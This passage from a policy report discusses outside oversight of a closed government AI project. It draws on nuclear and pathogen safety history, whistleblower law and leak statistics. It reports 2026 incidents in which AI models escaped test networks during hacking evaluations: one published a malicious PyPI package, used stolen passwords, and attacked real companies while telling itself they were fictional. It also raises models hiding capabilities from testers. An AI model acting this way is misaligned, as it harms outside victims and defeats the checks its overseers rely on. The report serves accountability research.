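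The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then sent them to other laboratories for developing detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live spores in its sample. Dugway had tested its own product but had missed live spores for more than a decade. When the Pentagon checked the 33 batches still in stock, 17 contained live spores. It eventually traced suspect samples to nearly 200 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. Nobody appears to have fallen ill.

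### Two kinds of inspector

AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* recounts how nuclear weapons plants operated for 40 years with little outside oversight, until press reports of contamination in the 1980s led Congress to investigate. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee them. After the 2001 anthrax letters, Congress greatly strengthened the Federal Select Agent Program, through which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture control dangerous pathogens and toxins.

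| | Safety Board | Select Agent Program |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Independent agency with up to five members | Offices within two civilian departments |
| Sites covered | The Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities | Government, university and private laboratories |
| Right to look | "Prompt and unfettered access" by law | Registration, inspections and compulsory accident reports |
| Strongest power | A recommendation the Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject | Suspending or revoking permission to hold the pathogens |
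| What the public sees | Recommendations, letters and, until 2026, regular inspectors' reports | Mostly national totals, with few laboratories named |

The Board relies on its expertise and on the embarrassment an Energy Secretary would face for publicly refusing its recommendations. The Secretary can still refuse, and did reject a 2019 recommendation about accidents at the tritium plant in Savannah River, South Carolina. The Board then asked for yearly progress reports, but it did not receive the one due in April 2026.

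Under the Select Agent Program, a civilian health agency can stop work at a military laboratory. In July 2019 the CDC suspended the registration of USAMRIID, an important Army laboratory, after an inspection. Staff had not consistently followed safety procedures, and a chemical system for treating waste water had mechanical problems. The institute had installed that system after a flood damaged its steam steriliser in 2018. No pathogen is thought to have escaped. Some research resumed in November 2019 and the rest in March 2020. The CDC cited national security when it declined to explain its decision in public, and most of the explanation came from the institute's own spokeswoman.

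The Program's inspectors did not notice that Dugway was shipping live anthrax, although Dugway was registered with the Program throughout those years. The Government Accountability Office pointed out in 2017 that the CDC and the Agriculture Department, which run the Program, also ran some of the laboratories it regulated. Still, the Program's officials did not work for the Army, and they could close an Army laboratory without the Army's permission.

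The Program kept its legal powers in 2025, but the CDC cut about 2,400 jobs that April. The same month, the National Institutes of Health, which owns the high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, ordered a halt to work there over safety concerns that officials described only vaguely.

### How the Safety Board lost its access

In practice the Board sees only what the Department of Energy agrees to show it. In May 2018 the Department issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. Board staff testified at a hearing that August that they had since struggled to get information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and about safety at its plutonium facility (Insurance Journal, 2018). Department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety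 and refused to suspend the order.

Congress responded by amending the law through the defence act for fiscal year 2020. The Energy Secretary may now deny access only to people who lack the right clearance or do not need the information for their work. The Board may also see drafts and internal deliberations, as long as it does not publish them. The DNFSB (2020) still reported one denial and several delays in the first half of 2020. The two agencies signed an agreement on access in 2022. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 28* recorded no denials in 2021 or the first half of 2022, and the DNFSB (2025) reported none for the first half of 2025.

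By then the Board had also lost its quorum of three members, having dropped to two when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) noted that the Board had not had all five members since before the pandemic. The American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* reported that another member's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027. The Board had delegated some powers to its staff so that they could keep working. According to Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025), their unfinished work included the Los Alamos plutonium facility.

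Unanswered requests began to accumulate the same month. In early 2026, the part of the Energy Department that makes nuclear weapons stopped inviting Board staff to its regular safety call and cut off their access to databases at the Nevada test site. On 10 March, two senior officials told the Department's field offices to withhold draft rules from the Board and to refer any request that might exceed the Board's authority to headquarters. They argued that the Board only gives advice, that some buildings on these sites are non-nuclear or unrelated to weapons, and that officials need to deliberate in private.

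In a letter to the Energy Secretary that April, the DNFSB (2026) replied that the law lets the Board decide what access it needs. The officials had also cited a rule that weapon safety is not the Board's responsibility, but left out the next sentence, which entitles the Board to any weapons information it needs for its own work. The Board seems to have a much stronger legal argument, especially about drafts, because Congress had already settled that question. But it cannot enforce the law beyond complaining to Congress.

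In July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2026) complained of eight explicit denials of access in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. It had been unable to review the electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. The Department of Energy also refused to hand over the technical reviews that supported permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at two Pantex facilities, saying they were for internal use.

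The public also lost information. That summer the Board stopped posting its inspectors' regular reports while it worked out with the Department how to review them for sensitive content, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. In August the Department remade Hanford's citizens' advisory board without the agreement of the other parties involved in the clean-up, according to The Spokesman-Review's *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026). The dispute was still going on in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) covered the Board's exclusion from records of hazardous work in Nevada.

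This history matters for AI because the Gladstone report expected the Department of Energy to own a sealed AI project. Congress could give an AI inspector strong legal access rights, as it did for the Board, and the Department could still ignore them while the inspector's seats were vacant. An inspector outside the Department with the power to suspend work would be in a stronger position because the project would have a reason to answer its letters.

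### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo set out the main argument that secrecy would make advanced AI itself less safe. He guessed that companies at the time announced new capabilities three to nine months after achieving them. He expected them to wait longer once their models could automate AI research, because they would fear public alarm, faster competition and government intervention.

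During that time, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the models were misaligned, meaning they had goals or habits their developers did not intend. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read the results and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo distinguished failures that a model would try to hide from ordinary ones, which developers can find and fix later. If a model more capable than its developers tries to hide a failure and already has wide access to their systems, missing it even once could be catastrophic. He thought secret development would most likely end with misaligned models that their owners believed were safe.

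He also worried that if the models did obey their owners, those few people would have more power than anyone before them and might be tempted to use it to avoid answering for risks they had taken earlier.

Kokotajlo once thought that openness would speed up a dangerous race. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as fast as they could, and that China would probably learn of a secret project anyway, as the Soviet Union had learned of the Manhattan Project. He proposed that companies publish the capabilities of their internal models and their reasons for thinking them safe, let employees criticise those reasons without prior approval, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. He estimated that this would increase the brainpower spent on finding problems by a factor of 10 to 1,000. He did not want companies to publish their weights.

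In an online reply to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader doubted that publicity would spread power, because whoever sets the model's goals would still hold it, and the president could simply take control if the company told him. The reader seems right about who would make the decision, and Kokotajlo conceded that it would still be the same small group. But publicity could alert courts, legislators and voters while they had time to act.

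Another reader pointed out that American companies probably spy on one another less effectively than Soviet intelligence spied on Los Alamos. Publishing results could therefore tell competitors a lot by showing which research directions work, and could attract investment to those directions. A third replied that people in the industry mostly know already, while everyone else can dismiss the rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them. None of them had good data on how much disclosure would help competitors. It probably depends on what a company discloses. A test score may encourage a rival to invest more but does not show how to reproduce the result.

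AI companies had been reluctant to give academics models without safeguards, and a critic asked why they would now accept the risk of misuse. Another commenter answered that companies could screen the researchers' use with automated filters, and that limiting access to 10,000 people would also reduce the risk. The critic agreed that good monitoring was feasible, especially if people using AI assistance also checked about one conversation in a thousand. Ten thousand accounts would still be a problem for a site built to the SL5 standard, because each account needs a connection through the air gap.

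Kokotajlo's point about too few checkers is therefore more convincing than his hope that disclosure would spread power. The nuclear and biological cases support the point about checkers, since outsiders found the plutonium at Rocky Flats and the live spores from Dugway.

### AI models that entered real systems during tests

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into the computers of a made-up company and find a hidden piece of text. They usually switch off some safeguards to see the model's full ability, so the test network should have no way out. In 2026 four leading developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had got out of the test network during such tests.

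| Developer | How the model reached the internet | What it entered | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Through a software flaw that nobody knew about | Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | From OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic | Through an outside tester's misconfigured network | Several organisations' systems, in four incidents | From Anthropic, 30 July and September |
| Meta | Through the same tester's misconfigured network | One unnamed company | From Meta, 5 August |
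| Google | Through an unintended connection at the same tester | Three companies | From a newspaper, September |

The tester, the security firm Irregular, had built exercises for several of the companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business that had the same name as the fictional target. One of Google's Gemini models made a similar mistake and guessed passwords until it got in, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Google said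 that Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real.

A working air gap would have prevented these break-ins. In the Claude, Meta and Gemini cases, the test network had an internet connection it should not have had. OpenAI's case was different, as Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explained, because the model had to find its own way out. But a software flaw cannot let a model reach the internet if the network has no physical connection to it. Someone also has to check that the gap exists. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until months after some of the tests.

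Some testers want models to have access to the real internet because it makes tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Researchers at a strictly isolated site would have to learn about some behaviour from simulations.

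How these incidents came to light matters as much as what caused them. OpenAI published its case on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin searching 141,006 of its own test runs two days later. Anthropic found three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In August, while gathering records for a planned investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

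Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents mainly as operational failures, since the models had been told they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. In September, after a closer analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. One of the company's newer monitoring systems would have missed the attack because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The company found no attempt to hide evidence, so this was not the kind of deliberate concealment that Kokotajlo feared. But the change in explanation shows that a developer's first account can be too favourable even when disclosure is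 quick and detailed.

Other companies disclosed less. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular in a statement quoted in Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called the company's statement brief and vague, although Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Google learned of its incidents from Irregular in late July but told the public nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* reported them in September. Google said it had notified the affected companies, and no law appears to have required it to do more.

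A secret site could have kept similar failures hidden for much longer. If OpenAI's project had been classified, its report might have been too, and Anthropic would have had less reason to search its own records. Better containment would also remove the outside evidence. If Mythos 5 had uploaded its package to a simulated copy of PyPI, no real company would have suffered, but Anthropic might have recorded a successful test and never examined how the model had reasoned. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed such serious recklessness. Martell could measure plutonium at Rocky Flats because it had crossed the fence, but a perfect air gap would leave outsiders with nothing to measure.

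In an August 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. A sealed site could meet the strictest containment rule and still classify all its safety failures, so Congress would have to specify that the disclosure rule covers such sites and who would receive the reports.

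## Dissent and whistleblowing inside a closed site

A federal rule on reporting AI incidents would apply to a site's managers. If they broke it, or wrongly judged a failure harmless, outsiders would probably learn of the failure only if an employee told them. That employee would have to get a warning past the same controls that stop spies.

### The route a warning has to take

Suppose an engineer at a sealed AI site finds that a model does worse on tests of dangerous abilities than in its everyday work. The model may be hiding what it can do, or the result may be chance. If another team had seen the same pattern in a different test, chance would be much less likely, but under compartmentation neither team can read the other's results. The engineer could ask other teams, but security monitoring tends to flag people who look into work outside their own tasks, and the guidance in the SL5 Standard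 treats conflicts with colleagues as a possible sign of an insider threat.

An employee who reports a concern needs nobody else if her manager takes it seriously. If he has a deadline to meet and tells her to drop it, she has to reach someone outside. But she can't bring a phone to work, the site logs her messages, and she may have to report her travel and foreign contacts. The monitoring deters her even if nobody reads the logs, because she can't know that nobody does.

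Most of the people an employee at a closed site might tell about a problem lack the clearance to hear it. She would risk prison by explaining it to a reporter, an ordinary lawyer or most congressional staff. A senator on the intelligence committee could listen, but might not have access to that particular programme and would need a technical expert to judge whether she was right. She also can't take the test records with her, so the senator would have to weigh her memory against whatever documents the site chose to produce.

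Security controls that can catch staff leaking a site's methods will also catch them leaking a warning. A site that protects its methods searches bags, reads messages and limits whom its staff meet, and a one-page warning would have to pass the same checks as a one-page description of a training method. A reviewer could tell the two apart by reading them, but the reviewer works for the site, so management would see the warning before anyone outside did.

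Resigning doesn't remove these limits. Many people with access to secret programmes sign a lifelong promise to submit their writing for government review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim the book contained secrets. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left Los Alamos in late 1944 once he knew Germany was not building a bomb, had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going.

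Researchers at private AI companies can still resign publicly. In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that their main motive was the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher.

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The best-documented attempt to send a warning out of a closed project began at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory on 2 June 1945, when Arthur Compton, who ran it, told his staff about the Interim Committee, the group of senior officials under Henry Stimson that advised on the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Compton believed scientists should take part in the decision. His briefing led seven of them to write a report.

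The physicist James Franck chaired the group that wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The members, who included Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger". They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They also expected other nations to overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

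Franck took the report to Washington himself. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with one of Stimson's assistants, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Compton attached a note criticising the group for ignoring the lives that using the bomb might save. Historians don't know whether Stimson read the report.

The argument did reach some of his advisers. On 16 June, the Interim Committee's scientific panel wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). All four panel members held senior posts in the project. The committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and it reaffirmed this on 21 June. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that it is unclear how much the administration discussed the Franck Report.

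Military censors then altered every copy of the report, including the one in the National Archives. They inked out one sentence and changed "million" to "thousand" in a comparison of the bomb's destructive power with that of a rocket bomb. They also softened a line saying that military tacticians should not decide alone.

Szilard next tried to reach the president directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed the final version on 17 July. He had sent an earlier draft to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), he compared silence about the bomb with Germans' silence under the Nazis.

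The petition quickly gained signatures at Oak Ridge until military authorities stopped it. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, they called it a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. It did imply this, as any useful petition on the subject would have. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having agreed.

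General Groves treated Szilard as a suspect. In the letter now titled *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (1945), he asked Winston Churchill's science adviser about an earlier meeting with Szilard. Groves also commissioned a poll of the Chicago scientists. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. This option was so vague that both sides could claim the result supported them.

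The versions of the petition gathered more than 150 signatures, according to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*. The petition went through Compton to Groves, who held it until 1 August. By then Truman was still in Europe, and the order to drop the bomb had already gone out on 25 July. Truman probably never saw the petition. When Szilard tried to publish it after Japan surrendered, the Army classified it.

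A faster route would probably not have changed the decision. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and knew everything its other members knew. He argued in late June for warning Japan first, and he lost too. But a faster route could at least have let Truman learn that many of the scientists objected. Apart from the aide's lie, everyone who blocked or delayed their objections could give an honest reason, such as secrecy, saving lives or the proper role of scientists. An AI project's managers could likewise block or delay objections for honest reasons, without thinking they were suppressing anything.

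### The law on reporting classified wrongdoing

Szilard had no legal right to an answer. Someone in a similar position at a US intelligence agency today could use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

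An urgent concern under the Act can be a serious problem or abuse as well as a broken law, which is useful for AI, where much dangerous conduct is still legal. But the Act excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". This exclusion would almost certainly have covered the Szilard petition, and it might also cover an engineer's objection that her site should not train its next model yet.

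The process depends on the officials who pass complaints on to Congress. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The committees learned of it only because the inspector general told them, and they received it after about two weeks of public pressure.

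Despite its name, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid retaliation. Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama issued in October 2012, barred agencies from punishing staff for lawful reports, including by taking away their clearances. Congress later wrote similar protections into law and extended them to contractors. An employee who loses an internal appeal can request a review by a panel of three inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy, which the agency head may reject.

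Ordinary courts can do little for employees who are denied a clearance or lose one, because of the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Court held that the board hearing his appeal could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it was right to deny the clearance. Some constitutional claims can still go to court, but an agency can often get rid of a critic by revoking his clearance and then dismissing him for not having one. At a sealed AI site, where nearly every job would require a clearance, this could end a researcher's career in the field.

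None of these rules protects disclosure of classified information to the press. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass national defence information to people not entitled to receive it, and judges have generally refused to let defendants argue that the public benefited.

A site run by contractors for the Energy Department would mostly come under a different law, which covers federal contractors outside the intelligence agencies. It protects workers who tell Congress or an inspector general about a substantial danger to public health or safety, and lets them eventually sue if they are punished. That is better protection than intelligence staff have, though a revoked clearance would still raise the problem in *Egan*.

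### Thomas Drake and Edward Snowden

Thomas Drake became a senior executive at the NSA in 2001. He believed the agency was spending enormous sums on a failing data-analysis system, Trailblazer, after rejecting a cheaper one with better privacy protection. He also thought its new domestic surveillance was illegal. He took these concerns to his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional staff, and helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate a complaint by several former colleagues. The Pentagon's report supported much of the criticism of Trailblazer, but it was secret.

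After these efforts achieved little, Drake contacted a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*. He said he gave her only unclassified information. The FBI searched his house in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, mostly for keeping documents. He faced up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed just before trial in June 2011. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding the authorised use of a computer, and received a year's probation. By then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

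Edward Snowden has said that Drake's treatment convinced him official channels would not work. He copied a very large number of files and gave many to journalists in June 2013. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since. He says he raised concerns with colleagues before the leak. The NSA found only one relevant email, in which he asked about the legal rank of different orders. The 2012 directive did not clearly protect contractors like him.

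Snowden's leak led to a court ruling and a change in the law, which Drake's years of internal complaints had not. It also did more damage. In 2016 the House intelligence committee reported that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Inspectors general resolve many lesser, unpublicized complaints, so these two cases don't prove that official channels are useless, but they suggest that when a channel visibly fails someone, other employees may decide to skip it. An AI engineer who copied files in bulk for a reporter might give away methods that a rival state could use, so the security staff of a sealed site also have reason to want a channel that employees trust.

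### Protection for AI workers

Most frontier AI work is not classified, so the rules for secret government work don't apply to it, and until recently few other rules did. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. The company backed down after press coverage.

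That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which appears in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish those who went public after other processes had failed.

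California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a problem may have no protection under it.

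Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors generally when they report weak security or dangers to the public. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen the proposals it was considering.

Congress may remove some state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft in June, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) covered a Senate draft in September. Both drafts would override state AI laws. Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive depends on the final wording.

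Unlike American law for classified work, EU law protects some whistleblowers who go to the press. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who go to the press if the danger is imminent, or if they reported to the authorities and got no adequate response in time.

| Rules | Whom a worker may tell | What happens if the work becomes classified |
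|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Supervisors, some colleagues, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Reports to cleared people might keep their protection, but the law yields to conflicting federal contracts |
| Proposed federal AI Act | Supervisors, regulators, Congress | Job protection might survive, but only for reports to cleared recipients |
| EU directive and AI Act | Employers, authorities and sometimes the press | Neither overrides national secrecy rules, and the AI Act excludes purely military and national security systems |
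| US rules for intelligence agencies | Inspectors general, agency heads, intelligence committees | They begin to apply if an intelligence agency runs the project |

Classification would remove most of the new protection for AI workers, including all protection for talking to the press. SB 53 would still cover a private company that isolated its own site without classified contracts, but the company's staff would have trouble getting evidence out.

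### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. METR published a detailed report in late August, and the dismissals became public on 1 October.

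OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear company policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or Hugging Face. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

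The researchers gave a different account in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said that the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said it had given her access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had failed to remove the access when she asked. Balesni believed that all three had been dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, and feared that the company might use their dismissal to limit outside auditors' access.

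Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, including the privacy of those involved. But a company that wanted to silence critics could make the same short statement. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar case, in which OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal is retaliation.

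SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if his account is correct, because the law does not protect reports made to an outside evaluator. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

The three researchers could at least publish their side. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight existed. At a classified site, they would have had to submit their letter for review before publishing it, and the government could have revoked their clearances without defending its reasons in court.

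### How often secrets leak

Some people expect large secrets to come out anyway. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offered a simple way to estimate the odds. If N people know a secret, and each has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, then over t years the chance that at least one of them does so is approximately

P = 1 − exp(−Npt)

Npt is the expected number of leaks, and exp(−Npt) is the chance that there are none. Grimes's own formula differs slightly but gives nearly the same results when Np is small.

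Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets. For the NSA's PRISM programme, which Snowden revealed, he assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees knew of it, that it had lasted six years, and that the chance of exposure by then was at least even. This gives a p of about 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure. A scandal over faulty forensic work at the FBI gives 245 in a million, sixty times as much. He used the lowest figure because he wanted to show that even very discreet people could not have hidden a faked moon landing.

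If each person has a 0.00000409 chance of leaking in a given year, a site with 5,000 people has about a 10 per cent chance of a leak over five years (5,000 × 0.00000409 × 5 ≈ 0.10).

| People who know | Yearly chance per person | Time | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.09 in a million | 5 years | About 10% |
| 5,000 | 4.09 in a million | 6 months | About 1% |
| 200 | 4.09 in a million | 5 years | About 0.4% |
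| 5,000 | 245 in a million | 5 years | More than 97% |
| 200 | 245 in a million | 6 months | About 2% |

Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error in how the original model handled groups that shrink over time. The correction does not affect these results, which assume a constant number of people. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same formula for groups of constant size.

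The estimate of p is much less reliable than the formula. If only a tenth of the NSA's staff knew about PRISM, p would be ten times higher, and the chance of a leak from the 5,000-person site would rise from 10 per cent to about 64. On the other hand, all three examples are secrets that came out, and leaving out programmes that never leaked pushes p up. Grimes accepts that this may be a bias but thinks his other assumptions more than offset it.

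The rate at which people leak also varies. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a secret is more likely to come out when the people who could reveal it have little to lose and much to gain. Searches and the threat of prison make leaking harder and riskier at a sealed site, but an employee who fears for humanity's survival might see more to gain from it. One leak can also encourage or frighten others, whereas Grimes assumed that each person acts independently.

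The chance that a secret gets out depends heavily on how many people know it, as the Manhattan Project shows. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. If all of them had known about the bomb for three years, Grimes's low estimate of the leak rate would give a 78 per cent chance of exposure. The public learned nothing until Hiroshima, largely because most workers did not know what they were making. Soviet intelligence, however, had several sources inside the project. Grimes's model counts any leak as exposure, but a leak to a foreign spy does not improve accountability.

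Leaks are a poor substitute for oversight. If 200 people at an AI site knew of a dangerous result that would matter within six months, even Grimes's highest leak rate would give only a 2 per cent chance that anyone outside heard of it in time. The site's security staff would also try to reduce that chance.

### Lawful routes out of a sealed site

Employees can report concerns without taking information off the site if someone with authority can come in to hear them. Congress could name a small group of cleared recipients, such as an inspector general, committee staff from both parties and a few technical experts. The site would give every employee the recipients' names on the first day and provide an unmonitored room where they could talk. An engineer with suspicious test results could then point a recipient to the records, and the recipient could order the site to preserve them before her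 managers could delete them.

Adding recipients seems to raise the risk of a leak only slightly. By Grimes's low estimate, letting 20 more people know a secret would add about 0.04 percentage points to the chance of a leak over five years. The real increase might be larger because foreign spies would know whom to target, but it would still be small compared with the risk from thousands of employees. The recipients shouldn't all depend on the president, since President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once in January 2025.

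An employee also needs a lawyer before deciding what to report, and the lawyer needs a security clearance to understand the problem. The government currently controls that clearance as well. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the 2019 whistleblower, and a federal judge blocked the order that December. A standing list of cleared lawyers, whom an independent body could remove only for cause, would make this kind of pressure harder to apply.

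Protecting the employee's clearance is harder because a spy could file a complaint to avoid removal. The site could cut off a suspect's access to sensitive systems at once, but keep paying him and leave his clearance formally in place until an outside panel rules. The panel's decision would have to bind the agency, unlike the recommendations available now. In *Egan* the Supreme Court noted that courts are reluctant to intervene in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress could give courts a larger role. The executive branch would probably argue that the Constitution forbids this.

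Deadlines would prevent officials from rejecting a warning by ignoring it. If the recipient did not answer in time, the report would go automatically to the congressional committees. Employees should be able to report bad decisions as well as broken rules, so Congress would have to drop the 1998 Act's exclusion of policy disagreements or create a separate route for them, such as the formal dissent channel that some designers of a national project have proposed. The existing deadlines may be too long for AI. Szilard's final petition was dated 17 July 1945, eight days before the order to use the bomb, whereas a complaint under the 1998 Act can take 21 days to reach Congress and the EU directive normally allows three months for a substantive reply.

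## Independent evaluators inside the security perimeter

A reporting channel helps only if an employee notices a problem and decides to use it. Overseers who work at a site every day can look for problems themselves without taking the site's secrets away. American regulators have stationed people inside nuclear power plants and large banks for decades. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began trying a voluntary version of this with outside evaluators.

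### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident. Most sites have traditionally had at least two. The plant's owner must give them an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors read maintenance records, watch the control room and sit in on meetings. They report to an NRC regional office, which publishes most of their findings. The NRC can order a plant to shut down.

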